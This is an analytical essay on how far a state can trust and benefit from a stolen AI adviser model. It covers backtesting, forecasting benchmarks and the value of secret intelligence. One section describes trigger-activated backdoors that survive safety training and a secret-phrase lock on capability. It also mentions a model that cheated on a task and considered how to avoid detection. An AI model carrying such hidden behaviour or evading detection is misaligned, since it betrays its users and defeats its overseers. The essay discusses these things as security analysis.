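A leader who wants to know how far to trust an adviser needs a record of questions whose answers have since become known. Suppose the leader's staff want to tell an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time from one that is right 70 per cent of the time. They accept a 5 per cent risk of passing an adviser that is really at 70, and want an 80 per cent chance of passing one that is really at 80. The usual formula gives the number of questions, *n*:

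*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 119

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. The square roots measure how much luck affects each adviser's score. To pass, an adviser would need to get at least 92 of the 119 questions right.

A leader who faced five comparable crises a year would need almost 24 years to collect 119 of them. A four-year term would provide only 20, and with one question per crisis, the worse adviser would do at least as well as the better one nearly three times in ten. Asking several questions about each crisis would not help much, because a system that is wrong about a foreign president will probably get all the related questions wrong.

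Smaller differences in accuracy take longer to detect, and telling an adviser that is right 75 per cent of the time from one that is right 70 per cent of the time takes about 500 questions. Forecasts given as probabilities are also slow to check. The staff would need about 136 forecasts of a 30 per cent chance, like the one in the mobilisation example, to find out whether such events happen 30 per cent of the time rather than 40.

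The owner's leader also cannot have calibrated trust in how the adviser handles major crises until the adviser has handled many of them. The leader probably does have experience of the system on everyday questions, and advice from staff who have learned its faults.

### Can the thief test the model on past events?

A thief can test the stolen model without waiting for new crises, by giving it thousands of questions about past events and comparing its answers with the outcomes, which is called *backtesting*. The thief's staff would choose events from after the model's training ended, so that the model could not remember what happened, and remove every document written after the date of the question. With 2,000 independent questions, an adviser that was right 80 per cent of the time would usually score within two percentage points of that figure. The test might take a few days.

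Backtests are most informative about public events that happen often, such as elections, votes at the United Nations, interest rate decisions and local ceasefires. They could show that the model is strong on economics but weak on one region, which is part of what the owner's analysts had to learn by experience.

Wars between major powers are too rare to test this way. Few serious crises will have happened since a recent model's training ended, and the older ones are probably in its training data. A system can also score well overall while failing on the cases that matter. If one border dispute in a hundred leads to war, a system that always predicts peace will be right 99 per cent of the time.

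A thief can partly get around the secrecy of the questions by testing the model on secret records of its own. An intelligence service with decades of old reports, for example, can check whether the model would have interpreted them correctly. But these tests only show how the model handles the thief's own sources and past problems. If an old case later became public, the model may also have learned the outcome in training.

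Advice is even harder to test than a forecast. Suppose the model recommends recalling troops from leave, the leader refuses, and the neighbour does not attack. The outcome shows that the troops were not needed, but not whether recalling them would have calmed the neighbour or provoked it. Experts could judge the model's reasoning instead, but if the model were much better than any human strategist, they might rate its best ideas poorly because they did not understand them.

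The thief could also steal the owner's test results. If the owner keeps a file of past forecasts and outcomes, a copy might immediately give the thief 119 resolved questions. The file would be especially useful if it covered secret crises. But it would show how well the whole advisory system performed, and the model alone might do much worse.

Someone must then convince the leader. The West Point results suggest that future officers, at least, take account of testing that others did. A head of government might do the same, but would have to trust the staff who ran the test as well as the model.

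### What if the stolen goods are spoiled?

A rival that steals the system has one more reason to doubt it than the owner does, because the owner may have expected the theft and tampered with what the rival took.

The United States is known to have planned something similar against the Soviet Union. In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect Western technology, with an operating arm called Line X (Oleson, 2024, *Farewell Dossier*). Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell, later gave French intelligence 4,000 KGB documents about the programme. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov in the summer of 1981. Gus Weiss, then a White House official working on the problem, gives an inside account of what followed in *Duping the Soviets* (1996).

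The documents included lists of what the Soviets still wanted. Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States let Line X have some of these items, altered to seem genuine but fail later. According to Weiss, faulty chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines ended up on a gas pipeline, and false plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

Weiss thought the operation would succeed even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then doubt everything Line X had stolen. The good documents would lose much of their value, and the Soviets would have to spend time checking them along with the bad ones.

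The best-known part of the story is disputed. Thomas Reed, who served on the National Security Council at the time, wrote in a 2004 memoir that sabotaged software caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*. Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the region where it probably happened, called this "rubbish". In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he agreed that there was an explosion but blamed poor construction. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) found no American government documents confirming Reed's account. Weiss's essay mentions the turbines but no explosion.

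American agencies now recommend a mild version of the same tactic against distillation. In their September 2026 advisory on Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI developers who suspect a customer of copying their model to "subtly alter responses" to that customer. A company that trains on the altered answers would get a worse imitation and might not know why. The agencies also say the copiers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A copier could, for instance, send one question through several accounts and compare the answers.

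The developer also risks giving altered answers to honest customers. Suppose that 1,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of copiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 900 copiers and almost 10,000 honest customers. The developer would therefore have to choose changes that do little harm to ordinary users, and these might do little harm to copiers too. But because the advice is public, even a copier that received only genuine answers now has reason to doubt them.

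This defence does not protect stolen weights, because the thief runs the model on its own computers and the owner never sees the questions. The owner would have to plant the fault before the theft. Developers can train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase, date or subject comes up, and then to behave differently. Researchers have built such test models and found that ordinary safety training did not always remove the hidden behaviour. An owner could also train its adviser to give its best advice only when a secret phrase is present. The owner's scaffolding would add the phrase automatically, so a thief who took the weights without it would get a weaker adviser.

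Such a trap would also be dangerous for its owner, because a software fault that left out the phrase could cause the system to give the owner's leader bad advice during a crisis. There is no public evidence that any government has planted such a trap in an adviser, but a thief could not rule it out.

Backtesting would reveal a model that was bad at everything, but could easily miss a fault that appeared only on one subject. If the thief tests 500 randomly chosen questions and finds no sign of sabotage, it can be 95 per cent confident that sabotage affects fewer than about 0.6 per cent of questions like those. But the sabotage might appear only when someone asks about war with the model's owner, the subject on which the thief would most want good advice. If none of the 500 questions were about such a war, the test would not detect the sabotage.

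The thief does have some advantages over a spy service with a suspicious agent. Graves points out that people can pause, copy and question an AI system in ways they cannot with a human officer, and can study its weights. Researchers have also begun to translate parts of a model's internal activity into words. In one case, these partial translations revealed that a model that had cheated on a task was considering how to avoid detection. A thief with good AI researchers could try the same methods on a stolen adviser, and train it further to try to remove anything hidden.

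Graves also recommends that agencies recheck a model regularly as its developer discovers new faults. The owner can ask the developer about these faults, but a thief would have to find them alone or steal the reports. An officer in Lushenko's survey worried that China might have "adopted counters" to any technology that it also used. Similarly, an owner that learned of a theft would know the stolen model well and could search its own copy for questions that make the model give wrong answers.

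### Why did Stalin reject good intelligence?

Stalin's Soviet Union is the best-known example of a state that stole excellent information and then refused to believe it. In the spring of 1941, its agents sent many warnings of a German invasion. One of the best-placed agents was Harro Schulze-Boysen, an officer in the German Air Ministry. In mid-June, Soviet intelligence gave Stalin Schulze-Boysen's report that Germany had finished its preparations and could strike at any time. Stalin wrote an obscene reply on it, calling the man a "disinformer". Germany invaded on 22 June and destroyed more than 1,000 Soviet aircraft on the first day, many of them on the ground.

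Stalin had some reasons to doubt the warnings of a German attack. Earlier reports had named dates that passed without one, and Germany was spreading false explanations for its troop movements. Winston Churchill had sent a warning, but Stalin suspected that Britain wanted to drag the Soviet Union into the war. These suspicions made each new warning look like more evidence of a plot, so accurate reports did little to change his mind.

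Stalin's intelligence service made a similar mistake with its agents in Britain. Kim Philby and four other men recruited after studying at Cambridge had supplied it with thousands of secret British documents. Some analysts in Moscow distrusted this material because they could not believe that Britain had let men with communist pasts into such sensitive jobs, or that it was running as few spies in the Soviet Union as the agents reported. In October 1943 Moscow concluded that the five were part of a British deception, and it sent a team to London to follow them. It still kept in touch with them, and it regained confidence in Philby in 1944 after other sources confirmed documents he had supplied.

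A leader who thought like Stalin could waste a stolen adviser in the same way. The better its advice seemed, the more he might suspect a trap, particularly if it recommended concessions to the state that had built it. But Stalin distrusted even his own agents, so he might also have distrusted a home-made AI adviser that warned of an invasion he did not expect. The suspicion in the Cambridge case lasted less than a year, and a modern intelligence service could compare a stolen model's forecasts with other sources much faster than Moscow could check a spy's documents.

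### What if leaders trust the stolen model at once?

A rival that has watched another state make a series of good decisions with an AI adviser may need little persuading to trust a stolen copy. Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust AI "by proxy", because they have seen how others use it. The Soviet bomb designers did something similar when they set aside their own design for the American one. In such a case, the owner's success helps build the thief's trust, and the stolen adviser could influence decisions within days.

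Quick trust is valuable if the model deserves it, but it also makes errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People may therefore fail to question the rare mistakes of an adviser with a brilliant reputation. Lauren Kahn told Scientific American that she expected slightly more automation bias just after the Pentagon replaced Claude, because staff would be looking for the old model's mistakes while the new one made different ones. A thief's analysts would have the same problem when they switched to the stolen model.

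The rival may also credit the model with accuracy that came from the owner's secret intelligence. In the invented example near the start, a new model was right 80 per cent of the time with a secret intelligence feed and 65 per cent without it. A rival that had seen only the owner's results would expect 80 per cent from the stolen model and get 65. Its leader might then take risks that would make sense if the advice were right 80 per cent of the time, such as moving troops in the belief that a neighbour will not respond. A week of backtesting could reveal much of the difference, but a leader who is already convinced may see no reason to wait for the results.

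## How much of good advice comes from the model, and how much from the rest?

How much the model contributes depends on how much the available models differ in ability. In forecasting tests, a weak model with plenty of news does worse than a strong model with none. But among the strongest models, access to fresh news makes more difference than the choice of model. How much secret intelligence adds is much less clear, because the public studies compared groups of people who differed in more than their access to secrets.

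*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) makes a related argument about the US military. Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, expects distillation to bring Chinese models close to American ones. Once the models are equal, Elbaum argues, the main advantage will be "the specificity and freshness of the data used to tune frontier models". The gap already looks small on the Arena leaderboard, where users compare models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent in 2026.

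Elbaum considers access to leading models necessary for an edge, and expects the Pentagon to keep its advantage for as long as American companies keep theirs. Elbaum therefore recommends protecting both advantages. The Pentagon would place its own staff inside AI companies to learn early what new models can do, and would pay the companies to delay public releases while the military had exclusive use. It would then train each model on fresh data from the regions where it operates, test every update automatically for lost abilities, and connect the model to the rest of the military's systems.

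The article does not measure how much any of this would improve decisions. Other researchers have measured something similar by asking AI models questions about the future and varying what the models could look up.

### What 287 questions showed about models and news

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, varied the model and the information separately. They asked eight models 287 yes-or-no questions as if it were 1 July 2026, then compared the answers with what happened. One question asked whether British economic growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6 per cent first published for the previous quarter. The statistics office published the second-quarter figure in August.

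In the FABENCH test, every model answered the questions in four settings: with no research tools, with an archive of about 20 million news pages, with a web search that filtered out anything published after 1 July, and with both the archive and the search.

They scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so lower is better. FABENCH converts the average Brier score, *B*, into an index on which higher is better:

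index = 100 × (1 − √*B*)

A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100.

| Model | Open-weight? | Index without research | Index with archive and web search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 54.3 | 58.4 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 53.8 | 58.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | No | 53.5 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 55.0 | 57.5 | 2.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 51.4 | 57.2 | 5.8 |
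| GLM 5.3 | Yes | 53.2 | 56.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 52.4 | 54.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Yes | 50.3 | 51.8 | 1.5 |

With research, the top five models score within 1.2 points of each other, and research improved each one's score by at least 2.4 points. A government using any of the five would therefore lose more by cutting off the model's access to news than by switching to another of the five. Two of the five are open-weight, so a rival could use them too. Elbaum's argument holds for the leading group on questions like these.

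It does not hold for the whole table. When both could do research, the best model beat the weakest by 6.6 points, which is more than any model gained from doing research. Even with the archive and the web, the weakest model did worse than six of the others did from memory, so fresh data cannot make up for a model that uses it badly.

All these scores leave a lot of room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra's 58.4 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.17, only 31 per cent lower than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent.

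### Did the models that read more do better?

Wang and colleagues also looked at why some models gained more from research than others. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. A model's gain had a correlation of 0.83 with the number of pages it read per question, but only 0.24 with its accuracy without research. They concluded that the ranking of models depends more on how much a model researches than on what it knows.

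That conclusion goes a little too far. A model that started high can gain little and still finish near the top. In the table, the rank correlation between accuracy without research and accuracy with it is about 0.79, so the models that were better from memory mostly stayed better. And with only eight models, one unusual model can change a correlation a lot.

The amount of reading also depends partly on the model. All eight models received the same instructions and could make up to 100 searches or other tool calls per question, but they chose how many to make. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without research, but it read less than one page per question, and research improved its accuracy only a little. Some of the differences in reading may come from the software, because Claude and the GPT models ran in their developers' own coding tools, while the others ran in a program the researchers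 wrote.

If an owner could fix a model's habit of reading too little with a prompt line telling it to read ten pages before answering, the improvement would come from the scaffolding, and a thief could write the same line. Nobody has shown that this would work, though. The models that read most may also be the best at using what they read, so making another model read more might not improve its advice.

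More sources of the same kind added little. The news archive alone produced about four-fifths of the average gain, and adding web search to it made no statistically clear difference for any model. A state that already reads most of the world's news might therefore gain little from buying another news database. Secret reports could still help, since they contain information that the news does not.

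### Why did news help least with geopolitics?

Research helped least with geopolitical questions, which were the most like those a leader would ask. The average model gained little accuracy or lost some, and Kimi K3 dropped by 4.8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the available coverage was mostly commentary and competing predictions. Research helped much more with health and technology, where companies and regulators often publish their plans. The nine subject areas each had 13 to 77 questions, so the differences between them are uncertain.

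In the earlier example of a neighbour that may mobilise its army, the model might find a hundred articles arguing about the president's intentions, none of them by anyone who knew what those intentions were. One reliable source in the defence ministry could be more useful than the whole archive.

Research moved the models' average forecast from worse than always saying 50 per cent to better on 41 of the 287 questions, and did the opposite on 11. On another 76, about a quarter of the total, the forecast was worse than that baseline with or without research. The researchers traced some of the errors to three causes. Models believed a specific but unofficial report over a newer official statement, followed a public consensus that was wrong, or applied a true fact to the wrong case, as when one model used the production schedule of one coin to predict the release of another.

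An experienced analyst would probably notice the wrong coin, and perhaps the outdated report. The wrong consensus would be harder to catch, because the analyst reads the same newspapers.

Two models with similar accuracy can also differ in how literally a leader can take their percentages. Claude Opus 5.5 scored within one point of GPT-6 Astra, but its stated probabilities missed the actual frequencies by 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for Astra. A leader who has learned how overconfident a model is can correct for this, and so can software.

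For 54 of its questions, FABENCH could compare the models with prices on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Every model did worse than the market without research, but with research six came within three points of it in either direction, and the best three scored slightly above it. The test kept betting sites out of the search results, so the models could not copy the prices. Its makers could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions, so it was not a perfect simulation of forecasting.

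### How can the model matter most and then stop mattering?

Results from the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) seem at first to contradict FABENCH. In its first four tournaments for AI systems, the choice of model made the biggest difference. Bots that gave a leading model a single simple prompt finished in the top five, and attempts to improve prompts automatically did not lift weaker models to the same level.

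Metaculus found that scaffolding made a much larger difference in the autumn of 2025, once most bot makers were using a leading model. Of the 39 who answered a survey, 34 were using one.

Both findings can be true, because a factor can only separate competitors who differ in it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a strong model adds 10 points to a bot's score and good scaffolding adds 8:

| | Plain scaffolding | Good scaffolding |
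|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0 | 8 |
| Strong model | 10 | 18 |

In a mixed field, every bot with the strong model beats every bot with the weak one. If the organisers gave every bot the strong model, all scores would be 10 or 18, and scaffolding would explain the whole difference. The model would still add 10 points to every score, but no bot would gain an advantage from it.

If one state stole another's model, both would have the same model and only the rest of their advisory systems would differ. The model could still be important, because stealing it might have greatly improved the thief's advice.

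The later tournaments fit this explanation. Metaculus enters its own bots, which all use nearly the same simple prompt with different models. One of them won the tournament in early 2025. In spring 2026, none reached the top ten and only one finished in the top 20, according to Metaculus.

### Is good scaffolding worth nine months?

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in models. The estimate uses *peer scores*, which measure how much better a forecast is than other participants' forecasts of the same event. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with elaborate scaffolding beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the middle of that range, 8 points, equals about nine months of improvement.

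The nine-month estimate is rough, since the ends of the range give about six and 12 months. Metaculus also picked the top five after seeing the results, and some of them were probably lucky. The estimate assumes that models keep improving at the same pace. If they improved twice as fast, the same scaffolding would be worth four or five months.

The features that winning bots shared were mostly simple. Winners used about 1.75 sources of research on average, and the rest used one. Winners made about 28 calls to a model per question, while the others made seven. The winners' calls were typically to research, forecast, criticise the forecast and combine several answers. Many winners also limited how extreme a forecast could be, which avoids a very bad score when the bot is certain and wrong. These are correlations from a small survey, and a developer whose bot makes 28 calls may also be more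 careful in other ways.

Checking for errors mattered too. One developer's bot lost 80 points on a single question because it mixed up the units. An advisory system could make the same sort of mistake by confusing brigades with battalions, and the error could go unnoticed because nobody would be scoring its answers.

Good scaffolding does not seem hard to imitate. In the autumn survey, how long developers spent on their bots was almost unrelated to their scores. Some in the top ten had spent less than 40 hours, others more than four months of full-time work. The best bot with public code, which anyone can copy, finished 11th out of 173 in the spring of 2026. Scaffolding can therefore improve the advice a great deal without keeping its owner ahead for long. A government's scaffolding would take longer to rebuild because of its connectors, but the forecasting steps are not secret.

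### How do bots compare with professional forecasters?

Professional forecasters still have a small lead over bots in the latest comparison. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus gave 99 questions to ten of its professional forecasters and to the ten bots that had done best on other questions. It combined each group's forecasts, mostly by taking the median. The bots' combined score was 1.25 points below the professionals', with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above, so the result is consistent with a tie.

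In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots finished 20 points behind the professionals. Individual bots are still further behind than combined ones, and nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Combining a few strong bots improved the result, but adding weaker ones made it worse.

Many of these bots used models such as GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. The professionals may also have used AI to prepare their forecasts, so their score may not reflect human skill alone. A state with an adviser this good would still benefit from having good forecasters on its staff, though the benefit would shrink. The trend gives no reason to expect models to stay level with people once they catch up. If models keep improving, the staff's contribution would shift from making the forecast to choosing the question and supplying information that the model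 cannot find.

### What does access to secrets add?

The best-known evidence on the value of secret information comes from a contest between amateurs and intelligence analysts. In 2010 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a forecasting tournament for teams from universities and industry. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers, who had only public information, and trained some of them in probability. Intelligence analysts with access to classified reports forecast many of the same events on a *prediction market*, where participants bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast.

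In 2015, Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues compared the volunteers' forecasts with the analysts' on 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, by Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, reports that the project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the analysts' market. On a version of the Brier score, the volunteers had an average error of 0.15 and the analysts 0.23.

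This result is often taken to mean that secrets hardly matter. Before most of the questions had closed, a *Washington Post* column reported that the top amateurs had done about 30 per cent better than analysts who could read intercepts. As recently as January 2026, *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) repeated that the project had beaten professional analysts with classified access, without mentioning the problems with the comparison.

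The main problem is that the outcome depended on how the project combined its volunteers' forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, sets out three versions:

- A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.
- A prediction market among the volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market.
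- The project's best formula, which gave more weight to forecasters with good records, was 34.7 per cent better.

The formula also pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 100 per cent. The reason for doing this is that each volunteer knows only part of the evidence, so the average tends to be too cautious. Martin uses a typical version of the adjustment, in which a combined forecast *p* becomes:

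*p*^1.5 ÷ (*p*^1.5 + (1 − *p*)^1.5)

This turns 70 per cent into about 78 per cent, and leaves 50 per cent where it is.

Goldstein's team tried many formulas and chose the best, which favours the volunteers, although several others were within 2 per cent of it. The analysts had no such formula, so much of the 34.7 per cent reflects a better way of combining answers, which in an AI system would be part of the scaffolding. Tetlock has described the result in a similar way. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a statement that the margin over the classified market was about the same as that of superforecasters, the project's best forecasters, over its own public market.

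Comparing the analysts' classified market with the other group's market is fairer, and there the analysts gained no visible advantage from their secrets. But the groups also differed in other ways. Few people can take part in a classified market, so there was little trading, which makes prices less accurate. In a comment on Arb's review, a co-author of a white paper on government forecasting pointed out that analysts might have been betting outside their expertise, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa betting on the rouble. The commenter also cited experiments in which people gave information more weight simply because it was secret. If the analysts did this, some of their secrets could have made their forecasts worse.

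Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells forecasts, so they have an interest in the result. But they concede that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

### Did reading intelligence reports help?

A later study came closer to measuring the value of the reports themselves. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, asked five intelligence analysts to forecast events before and after reading a report about them. On average, reading the reports did not make the analysts more accurate. But they worked inside the intelligence services and may already have known much of what the reports contained.

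The study's main finding was that the classified prediction market beat traditional intelligence reports. Reports seldom give percentages, so the five analysts also had to estimate what probability each report implied. If a report called a coup "unlikely", one reader might take that as 10 per cent and another as 30.

The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2019 that the readers had let their own opinions influence these estimates. The analysts who were better forecasters also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five analysts. Mandel concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with five people's guesses rather than with the reports. The analysts' personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market's prices.

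Mandel criticized this study, not Goldstein's, although people often cite the two together. Arb notes that Lehner and Stastny published a reply. Mandel proposed a cleaner experiment in which some analysts answer a set of questions in the traditional way and others answer the same questions with a new method.

Such an experiment would be much easier with an AI model, because two copies would have the same skill and no memory of each other's work. An agency could give one copy the public sources and the other those sources plus the secret reports, ask both the same thousand questions, and compare the scores. No agency seems to have published such a test, though one may well have run it.

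### When one secret settles the question

Goldstein's questions had to suit thousands of volunteers, and their outcomes had to become public. These requirements exclude many of the questions for which leaders most need secret intelligence, such as what another government will offer in a negotiation or whether it is hiding a weapons programme.

In the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, prosecutors allege that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American soldier, made more than $400,000 on Polymarket by using classified information about the timing of the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. If the allegation is true, he needed no forecasting skill, and the classified information was probably more useful to him than any amount of public research.

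How much a secret source adds depends heavily on how reliable it is. Suppose public information puts the chance of mobilisation at 30 per cent. A source in the defence ministry raises the alarm 90 per cent of the time when the army is going to mobilise, and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. An alarm should raise the estimate to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 per cent, while silence should lower it to about 5 per cent. The expected Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.08, a reduction of 60 per cent.

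If the source instead raises the alarm 60 per cent of the time before a mobilisation and 40 per cent of the time otherwise, an alarm raises the estimate only to 39 per cent, and the expected Brier score falls by about 3 per cent. An agency with many such sources could have an impressive archive and still forecast hardly better than a newspaper reader. These figures also hold only if the reader knows how reliable the source is. Someone who trusted the weaker source as much as the better one would do worse than with no source at all.

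This may explain how secrets can be decisive in one case and yet not show up in an average over 139 questions. It also means an owner with one excellent source could have a large advantage on one subject and none on the rest.

A better method does not help a leader until an institution uses it. American intelligence agencies sponsored crowd forecasting between 2010 and 2020, and the results were often better than traditional analysis. The agencies owned the data and software and had evidence that the methods worked, but according to *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022), they struggled to incorporate the methods systematically into their reports.

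### What happened when the Pentagon replaced Claude?

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026 is a different kind of test because the model changed while the intelligence feeds, analysts and commanders stayed. Staff would hardly notice the change if models were interchangeable, but they would lose something, even with an equally good new model, if the old one's value depended on how well people and software had adapted to it.

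Some predictions were that switching models would take 12 to 18 months, finishing in 2027. Maven, the military's system for combining intelligence from many sources, switched sooner, although accounts conflict about when. The accounts may describe different events, since a contractor can install a new model well before the last team stops using the old one. Other offices may also still have been using the old model after Maven switched.

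Staff lost workflows they had built around Claude. But the databases behind those workflows had not changed, and people who had rebuilt a workflow once would presumably do it faster the second time.

The two models were nearly equal in quality, and no public figures compare the accuracy of the advice before and after the replacement. The replacement therefore shows how disruptive it is to change the model when everything else stays in place. A thief has the opposite problem of supplying everything else around the same model. The accounts of the change may also be biased, since the source close to Palantir had reason to call the swap simple, and users who liked Claude had reason to dwell on what they lost.

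The pace of approvals affects which model a leader's staff can use. Elbaum writes that new leading models appear every four to six months, and that the military's testing cannot keep up. If each replacement took 12 months, two or three newer generations would come out before the staff could use the one they were waiting for. The state might then be advised by a model that a rival could download for free, even if it owned the best one in the world.

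One official reportedly does in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and it measures speed rather than quality. The official may have a newer model at home, or may avoid slow software and security rules. The work done at home presumably also doesn't use secret files. But if the rules and software account for much of the difference, they make the government's model less useful, and a thief who ran the same model with fewer restrictions could work faster than the government.

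## How much of an edge would survive the theft of the model, and for how long?

After a theft, the owner would keep the part of its lead that comes from better data, staff and institutions. That lead would shrink as the rival improved in these areas, but it could grow again whenever the owner moved to a better model. A stolen model that outperformed every human strategist might help the rival make those improvements, but the rival would still have to wait for satellite launches, changes in the law and the next crisis.

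### An invented contest between two states

Suppose we score each state's advisory system on its model and on its complements, such as secret sources, connected databases and experienced staff. State A scores 4 on both. State B scores 1 on its model and 2 on its complements. B then steals A's model, so its model score rises to 4.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends on how the two scores combine to produce good advice. Three simple rules cover a wide range of possibilities:

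- The square-root rule multiplies the two scores and takes the square root. A weak part pulls the result down, but a strong part partly makes up for it.
- The average rule adds the scores and halves the total. Each part helps by the same amount however good the other is.
- The weaker-part rule takes the lower score. Improving the stronger part achieves nothing. Economists call this a Leontief rule, after Wassily Leontief.

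| Rule | A's result | B's result before the theft | B's result after | A's lead before | A's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 4 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times |
| Average | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.67 times | 1.33 times |
| Weaker part | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 times | 2 times |

With these scores, the theft doubles B's result under every rule, which halves A's lead. A stays ahead because its complements are better.

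The outcome depends heavily on B's starting complements. The next table shows A's result divided by B's after the theft, so 1 means they are level and a lower number means B is ahead.

| B's complements | Square root | Average | Weaker part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

If B's complements score only 1, B gains nothing from the theft under the weaker-part rule, because its result stays at 1. If they score 5, B overtakes A under the square-root and average rules and ties with A under the weaker-part rule. The most dangerous thief for A is therefore a state with excellent intelligence and a poor model. Such a state is also likely to be good at theft, since the spies who supply its secret reports could try to steal the weights.

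No one has measured which rule is closest to the truth, and it probably varies with the question. A strong model can do well at predicting interest rates from ordinary news, much as under the average rule. But if a leader asks what a foreign president has privately decided, the lack of a source may limit even a strong model, as under the weaker-part rule.

The square-root rule best fits the results of the FABENCH forecasting test, though eight models provide only a hint. Research raised the scores of the two weakest models by 1.5 and 2.3 points and those of the five best by 2.4 to 5.8. The average rule implies that news should help every model equally, so this difference counts against it, while the weak models' gains count against a strict weaker-part rule. A review of 74 studies, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, concludes that none of the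 AI techniques it covers works well in isolation. AI agents, for example, depend on their tools.

### How can a vital part give no advantage?

As in the forecasting tournaments, a part that both sides have explains none of the difference between them, even if it is vital. After the theft, the model is one of these parts, but A still needs it. If A had to go back to a model that scored 1, its result under the square-root rule would fall from 4 to 2, and B would be ahead. Equally good analysts on both sides would also explain none of the edge, however much each leader relied on them.

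In the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2026), Mulligan, the former CIA officer, gives an example from horse racing. The best gamblers used to be experienced people who could sense that a horse was sick or slightly injured. In the 1980s, gamblers with data and statistical models beat them and made enormous profits. Now every serious gambler has the data and the models, and the betting odds reflect the models' predictions. A gambler without the data and models would lose, but having them is no longer enough to win, and instinct matters again.

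Mulligan expects AI to do the same to technical intelligence such as satellite photography. Good images from space were once available only to states with space programmes. Today anyone can download some for free, or pay a company to photograph a chosen place in enough detail to show objects about 30 centimetres across. As such collection gets cheaper, Mulligan argues, the advantage will come from what only human sources can obtain, such as foreign leaders' intentions and files on computers with no outside connection. Mulligan used to recruit such sources, which may have influenced this view, but the underlying argument would hold even if AI made human spying cheap as well, because the advantage would then move to whatever was still scarce.

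### What happens as the years pass?

B would not leave its complements at 2. Suppose it closes half of the remaining gap every two years, measuring the gap by its logarithm so that equal percentage improvements count equally. A's complements start out twice as good as B's. After two years they are 1.41 times as good, and after four years 1.19 times. Under the square-root rule, *t* years after the theft, A's lead is

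lead = 2^(½ × ½^(*t*/2))

which gives 1.41 at the time of the theft, 1.19 after two years and 1.09 after four.

This assumes that A keeps using the model B stole. In practice A would replace it, while B's copy would stay the same. The table shows what happens to A's lead if B uses only the stolen copy.

| Years after the theft | A keeps the same model | A's model score doubles every two years | A's model score doubles every year |
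|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 2.18 | 4.36 |

If A's model improves at either of these rates, A's lead grows even as B's staff and data improve. Under the weaker-part rule, new models alone would not help A, because its complements would still limit it to 4, so A would have to improve both its models and its complements.

B could also switch from the stolen copy to an open-weight model once a better one came out. Suppose that open-weight models trail A's by six months and that scores double every year. Once open-weight models had overtaken the stolen copy, A's model would never be more than 1.41 times as good as B's. A's lead would be 1.41 after two years and 1.30 after four, compared with 2.38 and 4.36 in the table.

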